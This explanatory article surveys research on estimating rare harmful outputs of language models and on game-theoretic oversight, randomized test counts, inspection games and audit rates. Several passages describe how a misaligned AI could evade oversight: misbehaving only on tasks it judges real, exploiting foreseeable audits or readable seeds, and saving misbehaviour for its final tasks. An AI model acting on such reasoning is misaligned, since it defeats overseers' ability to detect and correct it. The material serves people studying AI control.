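Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts by having a language model write up to 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured the probability that each of four Claude models would give a particular harmful answer to each request. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

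The forecasts were less accurate over the full range of settings, which included test sets of only 100 queries. Across that range, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The bell-curve method's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

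Small risks can add up over many queries. If 100,000 users each send a query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance that at least one gets such an answer is 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk based on 1,000 test queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

In these experiments, test queries and later queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real users may change what they ask, especially if they are trying to evade a model's safeguards. The forecasts also assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. If a system misbehaves only when it sees that a task is real, its elicitation probabilities in tests will be too low, and forecasts extrapolated from them will understate the risk.

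### Faster ways to measure small probabilities

A tester can calculate the probability that a model writes a specific sentence, but there are countless ways to write a harmful answer. Estimating their total probability by plain sampling takes a huge number of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always picked its most likely token. When 10,000 answers were sampled per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

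Their faster method is *importance sampling*. They change the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the altered model gives the same answers 1,000 times as often. In 500 samples, the altered model produces about 50 harmful answers. Each counts as 1/1,000 of a harmful answer, so the total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original rate of 1 in 10,000. In practice, the ratio differs between answers, so the tester calculates it for each one from the two models' token probabilities.

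Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that innocent rewording can change the risk enormously. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who measures only one wording can therefore badly misjudge the risk when a user words the request differently. But estimates from 30% of a large set of rewordings predicted the highest risks in the other 70% well.

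Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probability of much rarer events by changing the model's weights. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. They tested it on two small models and on simple events whose true probability they could check. On such events, it also did better than the method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which changes a text step by step in search of unusual scores. That method found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

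Both kinds of importance sampling require the model's weights, but the method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* needs only the model's answers. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme behaviour, search for similar prompts that are at least as extreme, and repeat. If 10% of prompts pass each stage, a random prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing three. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write excessively long answers. Because the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, Eshra and colleagues warn that the estimates are for comparing models, not for predicting how often users would see the behaviour.

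*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using better estimates of single probabilities as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which could make the forecasts more precise.

### A random number of tests

An overseer can also randomize the number of tests before the real task, so that even an AI that remembers all its earlier tasks can't be sure whether the current one is real. In one of Chen and colleagues' schemes, every number from 0 up to some maximum is equally likely. With a maximum of 99, the first task has a 1% chance of being real. If a misaligned AI loses by behaving well in real use, it gains nothing by waiting, because any task on which it behaves well might be the real one. It therefore misbehaves on the first task, and the overseer catches it 99% of the time.

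The scheme requires the overseer to release an AI without testing it if she draws zero. If she can't commit to this, the scheme fails. After 99 clean tests, the next task has to be real, so a misaligned AI would misbehave. An overseer with serious doubts about the AI would therefore refuse to release it then. The largest possible number of tests becomes 98, where the same reasoning applies, and so on down to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that, without commitment, testing an AI with perfect memory doesn't help her. Tests are still useful without commitment if the AI has imperfect recall.

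### Audits that the system can't foresee

After release, an overseer may be able to check only part of a system's work. Game theorists model this as an *inspection game*. In the example below, the overseer's payoff comes first, and an audit catches misbehaviour in time to prevent the harm.

| | System behaves well | System misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits | −1, 0 | −1, −9 |
| Overseer doesn't audit | 0, 0 | −50, 1 |

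If an AI system gains 1 from misbehaving on a task that isn't audited and loses 9 on one that is, and an overseer audits a random fraction a of tasks, misbehaving is worth (1 − a) − 9a, or 1 − 10a, to the system. Auditing more than 10% of tasks therefore deters it. In general, the audit rate must exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty, so a heavier penalty allows fewer audits.

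If she can't commit to a rate, there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. A system that predicts an audit behaves well, so the audit is wasted, and a system that predicts none misbehaves. In the mixed equilibrium, she audits 10% of tasks and the system misbehaves on 2%. At 2%, skipping an audit lowers her payoff by an average of 0.02 × 50 = 1, the same as auditing does. Her average payoff is −1 per task. A heavier penalty would lower the audit rate but leave the misbehaviour rate at 2%, because the misbehaviour rate depends only on her own payoffs.

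If she commits to auditing slightly more than 10% of tasks and the system knows this, it never misbehaves, and her cost falls to about 0.1 per task. She has to keep auditing even though she never finds anything. The airport police benefit in the same way from revealing their odds.

All this depends on the system not knowing which tasks she will audit. If it can foresee the draw, it misbehaves on the 90% she doesn't audit, however heavy the penalty, and she loses an average of about 45 per task. She then does best to audit every task, at a cost of 1 per task. Partial warnings, like leaked patrol schedules, also hurt her, because if the system foresees some of the audits and behaves well on those tasks, she has to audit more often to deter it on the rest.

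| Share of audits that the system foresees | Audit rate needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Half | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| All | 100% |

A system can foresee audits if they follow a fixed pattern, if it can read the seed that generates the schedule, or if audited tasks look different. The safest remedy is to use a physical source of randomness to decide whether to audit a task after the system has finished it, so that there is nothing to foresee when the system acts. But a late audit can't stop harm that is already done, so it protects the overseer only by deterring the system or by catching it before its next task.

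Deterrence also needs a penalty. The obvious one for an AI system is withdrawal, but that doesn't deter a system that values only misbehaviour, because it gains nothing from good work and so has no reason to wait. If an overseer audits 10% of tasks and withdraws the system the first time she catches it, such a system will misbehave from the start and, on average, get away with it nine times before she does.

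The threat works much better if the system values its ordinary work even slightly. If it values each task done well a hundredth as much as successful misbehavior, its best strategy is to behave well until the last 43 tasks, when it has too little left to lose. To follow this strategy, it must know when the end is near. If it always expected about 900 more tasks, it would never misbehave, so the overseer has a reason to hide how many remain.
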